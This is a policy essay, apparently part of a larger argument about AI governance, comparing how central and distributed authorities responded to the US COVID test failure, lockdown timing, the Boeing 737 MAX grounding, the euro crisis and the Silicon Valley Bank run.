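The FDA heard about the fault at once but took longer to understand how serious it was. It dealt with test developers rather than the laboratories that used the tests, so it assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing. After media reports suggested otherwise, it asked the CDC, which replied on 21 February that only seven public health laboratories were using the test, but that these and its own laboratory were meeting the nation's needs. On 24 February the laboratories' association asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. Two days later the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out the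 faulty component. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories start using their own tests once they had checked them, and apply for authorisation within 15 business days. Seven laboratories had signed up within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

The earlier rule was not an outright ban. Any laboratory could have applied for an authorisation, but many didn't know that they could.

| Stage | Wuhan | The American test |
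|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Doctors and hospitals, about four weeks after the first cases | Public health laboratories, within days of receiving the kit |
| Reporting | City and provincial officials held cases back for about three weeks | The FDA learned how few laboratories were testing 11 days after the first fault reports |
| Deciding and acting | Beijing, three days | The FDA, five more days to allow a workaround and eight to admit other tests |
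| Correcting | Main laws revised after more than five years | The FDA tightened an overly loose rule on antibody tests after seven weeks |

The test was faulty partly because of a lack of command inside the CDC. The agency gave the job to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) found that the laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Under pressure to hurry, a second CDC laboratory made synthetic viral material while also making the test's ingredients, which it would normally have avoided for fear of contamination. An FDA official who visited found that nobody was in charge of the whole manufacturing process, according to The Scientist's *CDC Lab Contamination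 Delayed Coronavirus Testing*.

The FDA's visitor concluded that the test's design was sound and blamed contamination. The CDC's own investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, later found contamination in one component but a design flaw in another. A better-run CDC might have avoided both problems, but any agency will sometimes ship something faulty, and the United States had made this kit a single point of failure.

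Opening the market to more companies also brought in unreliable tests. On 16 March the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which detect past infections, without authorisation. By the end of April 164 commercially made antibody tests were on the market, and on 4 May the FDA began requiring their makers to apply for authorisation. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the FDA had sometimes sacrificed quality to make tests available.

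### Many laboratories in Europe and South Korea

European laboratories also received contaminated test materials, so the comparison is unusually close. Mögling, Meijer and colleagues (2020) report in *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* that 38 laboratories in 24 European countries could test for the virus by 29 January 2020. Many used the protocol of 13 January, written by a group led from the Charité hospital in Berlin. In Germany, hospital, university and commercial laboratories could run such a test without waiting for a kit from a national agency.

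Ten laboratories in eight countries gave details of contamination. They had ordered ingredients from eight companies, six of which delivered contaminated batches. Three central laboratories had to delay supplying tests to their regions by 7 to 14 days, and three others lost 2 to 7 days in their own work. The rest lost no time, because they had clean material from earlier orders or could work with another laboratory.

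The longest of these delays was nearly as long as the 16 days that American laboratories waited for permission to drop the faulty component. Europe did better mainly because a fault in one laboratory's supplies didn't stop the others from testing. Its laboratories weren't fully independent, however, because they shared a protocol. Sharing it had spread the test quickly, but Mögling and colleagues suspect that it also led to the contamination, because so many customers ordered materials for the protocol at once and companies then made the test ingredients and the synthetic viral material on the same production lines.

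In South Korea, a central agency prompted many companies to develop tests. Reuters reported in March 2020 that health officials had called more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station on 27 January, asked them for tests and promised quick approval. The officials approved the first test about a week later, at almost the same time as the FDA authorised the CDC's. South Korea therefore got its first test no sooner than the United States, but other companies were already developing more.

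Britain's experience shows that a country needs more than a good early test. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) reported on testing on 19 November 2026. According to the summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the country had a reliable test in January 2020, but nobody had coordinated its laboratory capacity, and widespread community testing stopped in March. Policymakers then had little information on how fast the virus was spreading. Somebody had to match samples to laboratories, a job well suited to a central office.

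### Which governments restricted sooner

Several studies found that democracies were slower to impose restrictions. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examined when the mostly rich members of the OECD adopted measures such as school closures. It found that governments tended to copy each other, and that those with stronger democratic institutions reacted more slowly but were more sensitive to what other countries did. *Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) also found that democracies were slower to restrict their citizens. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) followed 173 countries day by day from January 2020 to October 2021, and found that democracy and strong institutions both delayed restrictions and made them milder. Richer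 countries also imposed milder restrictions, but imposed them sooner.

Not every study found that democracies were slower. The 188-country study mentioned earlier found them faster, and Chen and colleagues found no significant effect. Chiplunkar and Das (2021), a study of 125 countries that appears in the review *COVID-19 and democracy*, found that non-democracies had stricter policies before their first case, but that democracies closed the gap in containment measures within a week of their own first case. On balance, democracies probably were slower to restrict people's movements, though perhaps by days rather than weeks. Even a week's delay would matter a great deal if cases doubled every five days.

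A study's result can depend on how it measures speed. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* counts the days from a country's first detected case. On average, governments closed schools after 13 days, restricted international flights after 18 and imposed national lockdowns after 21. Less democratic countries acted earlier. Countries that were badly prepared for an epidemic also acted earlier, after 10 days on average, compared with 22 for well-prepared ones.

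Part of that gap may come from counting each country's delay from its first detected case. A country with good laboratories finds that case early, so its count starts early. Suppose one country finds a case on 26 January and another on 10 March, and both close their schools on 16 March. The first country's delay is 50 days and the second's is six, although they acted on the same day. Countries that the virus reached late could also watch what had happened elsewhere. The shortest delays were in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. The averages also exclude countries that took no action within 30 or 45 days, so they leave out the slowest governments of every kind.

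Good preparation may also have made some governments complacent. In *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021) compared when European governments closed schools and imposed lockdowns. They found that governments rated as more effective acted later, and they suggest that these governments were overconfident about their own capacity. Gao Fu's 2019 remark and the British government's belief that it was well prepared both fit this explanation.

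Toshkov and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for central authority. More centralised European countries responded faster, as did those with a separate health ministry or a health minister with medical training. This is an association among a few dozen countries, so it doesn't show that centralising a given country would have sped up its response. But Hamilton would have predicted that centralised countries would respond faster, and the finding about ministers suggests that it also matters whether the person in charge understands the warning.

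The date of a lockdown is an imperfect measure of response time. South Korea never imposed a national lockdown in 2020 because it relied largely on testing and tracing. It would score lower in a study that measures only the severity of restrictions, because it avoided the harshest ones.

### What early restrictions achieved

Chinese cities that imposed several measures before their first confirmed case had 37% fewer cases in the following week than cities that waited, according to a study described in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* notes that China had reported only 3.2 deaths per million people by the end of 2020. But China kept its zero-Covid policy until December 2022, and Yang describes the policy's end as a "traumatic unraveling".

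*Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach, 2022) compared 40 countries in the first wave and found that the same restrictions reduced transmission more in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France. An early order may therefore achieve less than a later one if people can't or won't follow it.

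The most detailed estimate for a democracy comes from Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, concludes that the government should have imposed its first lockdown, which began on 23 March 2020, a week earlier. Modelling suggests that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, though like Lai's figures, this estimate is for a scenario that didn't happen. The inquiry also thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner.

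The number of people who had to agree doesn't explain this delay. A British prime minister with a large majority needs few others to agree, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* found that Boris Johnson's Cabinet was often left out of decisions. Limited testing and misleading assurances from the health department had kept ministers from seeing the danger, and in the report the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". By 13 March it was clear that cases were several times higher than previously estimated, but the lockdown didn't begin until ten days later. The report also describes a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of government.

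Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own governments, but their power to act independently was of little use while they waited for London to act first. The inquiry found that they relied too much on London to lead.

By the autumn the four governments were making more decisions for themselves, and their results differed:

- **Scotland:** a small group of ministers quickly introduced strict local measures. Cases grew more slowly, and Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown.
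- **Wales:** the whole Cabinet took part and mostly decided by consensus. Ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions, and a two-week lockdown began 18 days later.
- **Northern Ireland:** a politically divided executive made chaotic decisions. It imposed four weeks of restrictions from 16 October, although its advisers had recommended six.
- **England:** the government chose weak restrictions despite warnings, and had to impose a second national lockdown on 5 November.

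Scotland's speed supports the case for letting a small group decide, and the delays in Wales and Northern Ireland show that seeking consensus can slow a response. But England also left decisions to a few people, and it was the last of the four to impose a lockdown. With only four cases, the quality of the leaders could explain as much of the difference as their number. Having four policies did let the public compare results, which a single policy for the whole country would not have allowed.

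### Emergency powers and deaths in disasters

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and some of these let the executive take extra powers in the belief that this will save more lives. Two economists, Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, tested that belief in *Emergencies* (2022), using deaths in natural disasters. They found that more people died in disasters of the same severity where the provisions gave the executive more advantages.

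This counts against Posner and Vermeule's view that other branches should defer to the executive in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. However, the result is weak evidence about speed, because deaths in an earthquake depend heavily on how well people built their houses years before, and countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may have other problems that cause deaths. They also found that presidential democracies saved more lives than either parliamentary democracies or autocracies. This fits Hamilton's view better, since he recommended a single executive whom the public can remove.

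Stronger checks on emergency powers don't have to delay their use. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended time limits on these powers and regular reports on how ministers have used them, so that Parliament could scrutinise their use better. Neither would have delayed the lockdown of 23 March, because both take effect after the government has acted.

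## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, dozens of aviation regulators could each ban the Boeing 737 MAX from their own airspace without asking the others. The aircraft had entered service in May 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board both aircraft. China's regulator grounded the model the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft as safe, followed two days later and was among the last to act.

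### Four days in March

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on a Sunday, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On Monday, China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX. It had no flight data, but cited two similarities with an earlier 737 MAX crash: both aircraft were nearly new, and both crashed soon after take-off. The same day, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions.

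On Tuesday, regulators in Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Singapore and several other countries followed China, as did the European Union's aviation agency. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (Shepardson, 2023) reports that some of the FAA's own engineers wanted to do the same. One of them drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, and an FAA official noted that this suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Managers never reviewed the draft because it lacked detailed flight data. On Tuesday evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency had found "no systemic performance issues" and had no basis for grounding the plane.

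Better evidence arrived on Wednesday. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports that Canada grounded the aircraft because satellite tracking showed "possible but unproven similarities" between the two flights. That morning Boeing also held an urgent call with Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, who later described it to investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's staff overlaid the two flight paths on a screen and reported that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps had been up, the condition in which suspect software could switch on. Bahrami then told Elwell they needed to ground the fleet. President Trump announced the order at about 2:30 that afternoon. By then, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019), American, Southwest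 and United were the only airlines still flying the model.

Once Bahrami was convinced, the decision took only hours, as Hamilton would have expected of a single authority. The FAA's two-day delay came before that, while it waited for evidence it was willing to act on.

Independent action protected most of the world's passengers two days sooner, but those two days probably mattered little. If the 25% figure applied to the whole fleet of 387 aircraft, two days of flying carried about a 1% chance of another crash. US airlines had 74 of the aircraft, so their share of that risk was about one in 500. Each regulator could stop only its own airlines and flights in its own airspace, so China's order did not protect passengers on US domestic flights. There had been a much longer delay before the second crash.

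### The 132 days between the crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. That crash and the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Before the Lion Air crash, most pilots didn't know the system existed. On that flight the sensor was faulty, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

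Another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised they could use the cut-out switches to turn off power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, so the next crew never learned how the previous one had dealt with the fault.

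Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle such a failure, without mentioning MCAS. In December its staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019 and, as Bahrami told the committee's staff, relied on pilots in the meantime.

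Rough arithmetic shows why that may have seemed tolerable. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and flew for only about 110 such years in total. The December estimate therefore implied a chance of roughly 1% that a second crash would happen so soon, or perhaps 2% allowing for the years when the fleet would still be growing. Either the FAA was very unlucky or its estimate was far too low. The House committee's staff thought it was too low, because one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly to the same failure in a simulator.

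No other regulator grounded the aircraft during those 132 days either, which is the strongest evidence from this case against relying on the number of regulators alone. The regulators were legally independent, but they depended heavily on the FAA and Boeing for information about the aircraft. The FAA's estimate became public only in December 2019. Even Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with its details, and in February 2019 he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Foreign regulators began to act separately only after a second crash, which was public knowledge.

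### How Boeing's employees did the FAA's work

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, some of a manufacturer's employees check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. The arrangement saves time and uses people who know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing was also under heavy financial pressure to keep the 737 MAX on schedule, because Airbus was selling a competing model.

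The House committee found several cases in which these employees did not tell the FAA important things they knew. In 2013, one agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016, one raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS switching on repeatedly, both of which contributed to the crashes. He didn't pass these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address them.

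The committee also found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about a 2012 test in which its pilot took more than ten seconds to react, a result he considered "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to report the test. Later it greatly increased how far MCAS could lower the nose, but failed to submit certification documents about the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported that government staff involved in the flight tests had heard about changes to the system, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. Delegation can't explain that failure, because the information had already reached the government.

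The committee's staff blamed "regulatory capture" and described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety organisation, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. The staff worked for the committee's Democratic majority, but the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Republican Roger Wicker, was also critical. Its investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether the repaired aircraft could fly again.

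The Department of Transportation's inspector general, an internal watchdog, was more restrained, concluding in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But it also found that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system didn't ensure that Boeing's employees were independent enough.

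The FAA seems to have suffered from both ignorance and capture. Boeing's concealment suggests ignorance, since a company has little reason to hide a flaw from a regulator that would ignore it anyway. Capture better explains why FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts. It may also explain why the FAA let the aircraft keep flying after December 2018, when it already knew about MCAS, though its misplaced trust in pilots is enough to explain that decision. Requiring developers to disclose their test results would make a central AI authority less ignorant but no harder to capture. If the authority relied on developers' staff to interpret the results, it might become easier to capture.

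The FAA has since reduced delegation and then partly restored it. It checked the redesigned MAX itself instead of leaving that work to Boeing's delegated employees, according to HSToday. Boeing reorganised the management of those employees, but an expert panel quoted by The Air Current found that retaliation was still possible through decisions about salaries and furloughs. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's oversight of production was still "not effective".

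From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval before delivery, for some new aircraft. The FAA found comparable quality in its own weeks and Boeing's, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to the FAA (2026). Alternating weeks is a good way to compare inspectors, but this comparison tested routine checks on finished aircraft, and the MCAS failure occurred in the approval of a new design.

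### Could it have been a false alarm?

The FAA's defenders can argue that it behaved properly and that the other regulators were lucky. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* reports, from the inspector general's 2023 review, that some early data suggested the two crashes did not involve the same system. FAA officials were frustrated that foreign regulators were acting before anyone had data linking the crashes. If investigators had found a bomb in the Ethiopian wreckage, those regulators would have grounded hundreds of sound aircraft.

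Some of them also had other motives. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing an airliner to compete with the 737, and Airbus is European. Regulators probably also copied each other, as governments did with lockdowns a year later. According to the WHYY report, about 40 countries had barred the aircraft before Canada did, but not all of them had decided independently.

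Even so, grounding the aircraft on Monday was a reasonable gamble. Two nearly new aircraft of the same model, from a fleet of fewer than 400, had crashed within five months, which was itself evidence. The FAA wanted proof that the aircraft was unsafe, while China's regulator wanted reassurance that it was safe. The FAA still had no proof when it did act, and its emergency order refers only to "the possibility of a shared cause" (FAA, 2019).

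A mistaken grounding would also have been easy to reverse. If the crashes had turned out to be unrelated, regulators could have lifted their bans within days or weeks. The actual grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but most of that time went on repairing and reviewing a defective aircraft.

The FAA can act faster when the evidence is plain. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight, and the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day, for about three weeks, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. Everyone on board had survived and the damage was visible, so the FAA did not have to infer the problem from satellite data. The inspector general said the FAA's wait for detailed data in 2019 "aligned with its typical processes", but also called those processes "outdated". The inspector general's first recommendation, as listed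 by HSToday, was that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

The fastest major regulator in 2019, China's aviation agency, was itself a central authority that could ground the aircraft at every Chinese airline with one order, without persuading a court or a rival agency. The case therefore supports having several strong regulators, but not several weak ones. Nobody could have known in advance which approach a single world regulator would take. China's approach would have stopped American flights two days sooner, while the FAA's would have kept the aircraft flying everywhere until Wednesday.

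### Clearing the aircraft to fly again

Any regulator could ban the 737 MAX from its own airspace, but an airline needed permission from every country on the route to fly it abroad again. Among four of the main regulators, those that grounded the aircraft first were the last to let it return.

| Regulator | Stopped flights | Allowed them again | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | almost 33 months |
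| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 22½ months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 22 months |
| United States | 13 March 2019, hours after Canada | 18 November 2020 | 20 months |

The FAA alone took 20 months to approve Boeing's repairs, so having many regulators did not cause that part of the delay. Independent reviews in Canada and Europe added nine or ten weeks. When the FAA cleared the aircraft, it said foreign regulators had indicated they would be able to approve the same changes. Canada and Europe still added a requirement, a way for pilots to silence a distracting stall warning. Because Boeing had influenced some of the FAA's tests, a second opinion was worth some delay. The extra weeks also cost airlines much less than they would have in a busy year, because the pandemic had left them with more aircraft than they could use.

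China took a year longer than the United States to approve the aircraft, and its airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023. It's hard to tell how much of the delay was due to caution about safety, because relations with Washington were poor and China's zero-Covid policy had sharply reduced air travel.

Because regulators decided independently, some airlines could also fly the MAX again sooner. American Airlines resumed domestic flights with the aircraft in late December 2020, about a month before Europe approved it. If every regulator had needed to agree before anyone could fly, the MAX would have stayed grounded everywhere until China approved it.

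## Bank runs and the euro crisis

Financial panics are the strongest evidence for unified command. In a panic, people who act alone to protect themselves can cause the collapse they fear, whereas each regulator that banned the 737 MAX from its own airspace protected some passengers and made nobody else less safe. In July 2012, one sentence from the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) arguably did more to calm the euro crisis than two years of agreements between governments.

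### Why one lender can stop a run

Banks promise to repay depositors on demand but lend most of the money out for years. Suppose 100 customers have each deposited $1,000 in a bank. The bank keeps $10,000 in cash and has lent out the other $90,000, but it would get only $70,000 if it had to sell those loans quickly. If everybody wants their money at once, the bank can raise $80,000, so the first 80 customers get everything and the last 20 get nothing. Even a customer who thinks the bank is sound should therefore hurry to withdraw if she expects the others to, which is how a bank run can happen.

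A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, lends to banks that are sound but short of cash. In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot advised lending freely, on good security and at a high rate of interest. If the central bank lent $90,000 against the loans in the example, the bank could pay everyone, and customers who knew this would have little reason to run. If a rescuer had only $10,000, the last ten customers would get nothing, so people would still run. Only the issuer of a currency can promise unlimited amounts of it, and each currency has only one issuer.

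Governments can suffer runs too, because they repay old bonds by selling new ones. If investors fear a default, they demand a higher yield, or rate of interest, which makes a default more likely. For a government that owes a full year's national income, a lasting rise in yield from 4% to 7% eventually raises interest payments from 4% to 7% of that income. Britain could rely on its own central bank to buy its bonds, but Spain and Italy shared a central bank with 15 other countries.

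### Seventeen parliaments

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the country's deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. Investors demanded higher yields, and on 2 May 2010 the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. Slovakia later refused to take part, according to OSW's *Slovakia*, a commentary from a Warsaw research institute. The euro countries' share was made up of separate national loans, so the others lent without Slovakia.

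A week after the Greek agreement, governments created a rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF). In July 2011 they agreed to let it buy governments' bonds and help struggling banks. RIA Novosti's *Slovakia* reported that all 17 national parliaments had to approve the change, so this time a Slovak refusal could block it for everyone.

Slovakia had chosen to vote last, and on 11 October its parliament rejected the change. Santa and Lopatka (2011), in *Slovak parliament rejects euro rescue fund in first vote*, reported 55 votes in favour and nine against in a chamber of 150. Prime Minister Iveta Radičová had made the vote a test of confidence to force a coalition partner to support the change, so her government fell too. That party's leader, Richard Sulík, objected that the fund would turn the EU into a "debt union", according to Kovacheva (2011), in *Slovakia Rejected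 the EFSF Changes, the Government Collapsed*. His complaint was reasonable, since Slovakia was poorer than Greece. Two days later parliament approved the change with opposition votes. In return, the opposition got an early election in March 2012, according to European Sources Online's *Slovakia votes against expanded EFSF*.

Slovakia's rejection added only two days. The process took 84 days, from the leaders' agreement on 21 July to the final vote on 13 October. In the earlier model of unanimous consent, 17 actors would need about 34 days to agree, while five would need about 23. The risk of refusal also grows with the number of members. If each parliament is 98% likely to approve, the chance that all 17 will is only 71%.

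Whoever votes last can also demand a concession, which may have nothing to do with the danger. The Slovak opposition wanted an election in return for its votes. Meanwhile, the danger can grow too large for the agreed remedy. Thirteen days after Slovakia's second vote, euro leaders met again and agreed to stretch the fund's money further, because investors thought the fund was too small.

The ECB had supported the bond market while the parliaments voted. In August 2011 it began buying Italian and Spanish bonds, and Italy's ten-year yield fell from just over 6% to about 5%. But the ECB described these purchases as limited and temporary, which gave investors a reason to doubt that the money would last, as in the example of the rescuer with $10,000. In November the yield passed 7%.

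Governments later agreed looser rules for the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the permanent fund that replaced the EFSF. Its treaty took effect once countries providing 90% of the capital had ratified it. In an emergency, countries with 85% of the votes, weighted by capital, can approve a rescue. Only Germany, France and Italy have enough votes to block a rescue alone. Like the rules that did well in the five-actor example, the emergency rule requires several votes but not all of them.

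### "Whatever it takes"

Spain's ten-year bond yield reached a record 7.6% in July 2012. On 26 July, Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, told an investment conference in London that, within its mandate, the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro" (Draghi, *Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*, 2012). Spain's yield fell to 7% the same day (BBC News, *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi*, 2012).

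Six weeks later, on 6 September, the ECB set out a plan called Outright Monetary Transactions. The ECB would buy unlimited quantities of a country's bonds with one to three years left to run, provided the country accepted a programme of economic reforms. By the end of the year, Spain's ten-year yield was a little over 5%, and Italy's had fallen from about 6.6% in July to about 4.5%. Convex Trade notes that the ECB never bought any bonds under the plan.

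This is an impressive result for a central authority, but a council of more than 20 people approved the ECB's plan. Currency Thoughts' *ECB Fleshes Out a New Facility to Buy Sovereign Bonds* (2012) reported one dissenter, presumably from Germany. Under the EFSF's unanimity rule, that one vote would have blocked the plan. The case therefore supports majority voting over unanimity at least as strongly as it supports one body over many.

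The ECB also needed the slower institutions. It would buy a country's bonds only if that country had an agreement with the rescue funds. Draghi called the funds' role a necessary condition for the purchases (*Text of the speech by ECB President Mario Draghi*). Without the funds that the parliaments had approved, the ECB would have had to negotiate reforms with governments itself or buy their bonds with no conditions.

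The ECB had taken a long time to decide. Draghi spoke more than two years after the Greek rescue, and Reuters (2012) reported that the Spanish and Italian governments had for months wanted the bank to act. The bank's leaders had reasons to hesitate. The EU treaty forbids the ECB to finance governments, and cheap borrowing might have removed the pressure for reform. The bank also mistakenly raised interest rates twice in 2011, in the middle of the crisis, which affected all 17 euro countries at once. It reversed both increases by the end of that year, after Draghi took over.

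Legal checks did not slow the plan. Opponents challenged it in Germany's constitutional court, which referred the case to the EU's highest court. That court upheld it in June 2015, almost three years after the plan had calmed the markets. A panic is an unusual danger, though, because a credible promise can end it, whereas no promise would have stopped the coronavirus or repaired the sensor on a 737 MAX.

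### Washington in September 2008

The American response to the financial crisis four years earlier allows a comparison of executive and legislative speed. On Monday 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer whose failure could have brought down banks around the world. By Friday the Treasury had guaranteed money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts. Neither step needed a vote in Congress. For the guarantee, the Treasury used a 1930s fund meant for stabilising the dollar, according to *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office.

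A general rescue of the banks needed approval from Congress. On 20 September the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy their bad assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 8.8% that day. The House passed an amended version on 3 October, 13 days after the request.

Part of that delay improved the law. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress added oversight bodies, and after the failed vote it also raised the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would put money directly into banks instead of buying their assets, as it had first planned. If Congress had approved the first draft at once, the Treasury would have had two more weeks to carry out a plan it soon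 abandoned, though it might also have abandoned the plan sooner.

The Federal Reserve rescued AIG one day after letting Lehman fail. It acted quickly, but that doesn't show its judgement was good, and economists still argue about whether it could legally have saved Lehman too.

### A guarantee in one weekend

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, announced on 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. The next day, customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, a quarter of its deposits, according to DFPI (2023), the bank's regulator in California. Its managers expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion the following day. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days, so the run on Silicon Valley Bank was about 35 times as fast in dollars per day.

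GAO's timeline shows how the authorities responded:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday 10 March, 11:15 a.m. | California's regulator closes the bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over |
| Saturday | Federal Reserve and FDIC staff start work on the case for a full guarantee |
| Sunday, 1:30 p.m. | The Federal Reserve's Board meets to approve the recommendation |
| Sunday, 5:00–5:20 p.m. | The FDIC's board approves it |
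| Sunday, 5:56 p.m. | The Treasury Secretary authorises the guarantee |
| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | The three agencies announce it |

This guarantee needed the consent of three bodies. The law requires two-thirds of each board to recommend it in writing and the Treasury Secretary to approve it after consulting the President (Congressional Research Service, 2026). All three agreed in a little over two days, while the 17 parliaments had taken 84. It helped that Congress had specified in 1991 who must agree and on what grounds, that the boards were small, and that their staff exchanged drafts as they wrote. Everyone also knew that the banks would open on Monday morning. California's regulator, by contrast, had needed nobody's permission to close the bank.

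On Friday the FDIC followed its usual rule of choosing the method that costs its insurance fund least, and protected deposits only up to $250,000. That left 94% of the bank's deposits uninsured, according to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. Some companies couldn't pay their staff, and some sold their claims on the bank for 90 cents on the dollar. By Sunday evening the agencies had reversed the decision.

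GAO's *Federal Agency Efforts to Identify and Mitigate Systemic Risk* (2025) found that the guarantee probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week and stabilised the week after. Nobody knows what would have happened without the guarantee. Depositors who expect another rescue may also choose their banks less carefully. The FDIC estimated that covering uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed that Sunday, would cost $19.2 billion, which other banks would have to repay.

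### The year before the run

The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, knew about the weaknesses that caused the run. In November 2021 its examiners in San Francisco sent the bank six findings about poor preparation for a shortage of cash, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. In August 2022 they lowered the bank's overall rating for the first time in at least five years and began drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that the draft took more than seven months and that the bank failed before receiving it. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

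The San Francisco office had the authority to change the bank's ratings, but it usually sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington first. For a bank of this size, it needed their approval to take enforcement action. The review calls this approach "too deliberative". Officials had created something close to a requirement for unanimous consent inside an organisation that most people would count as a central authority.

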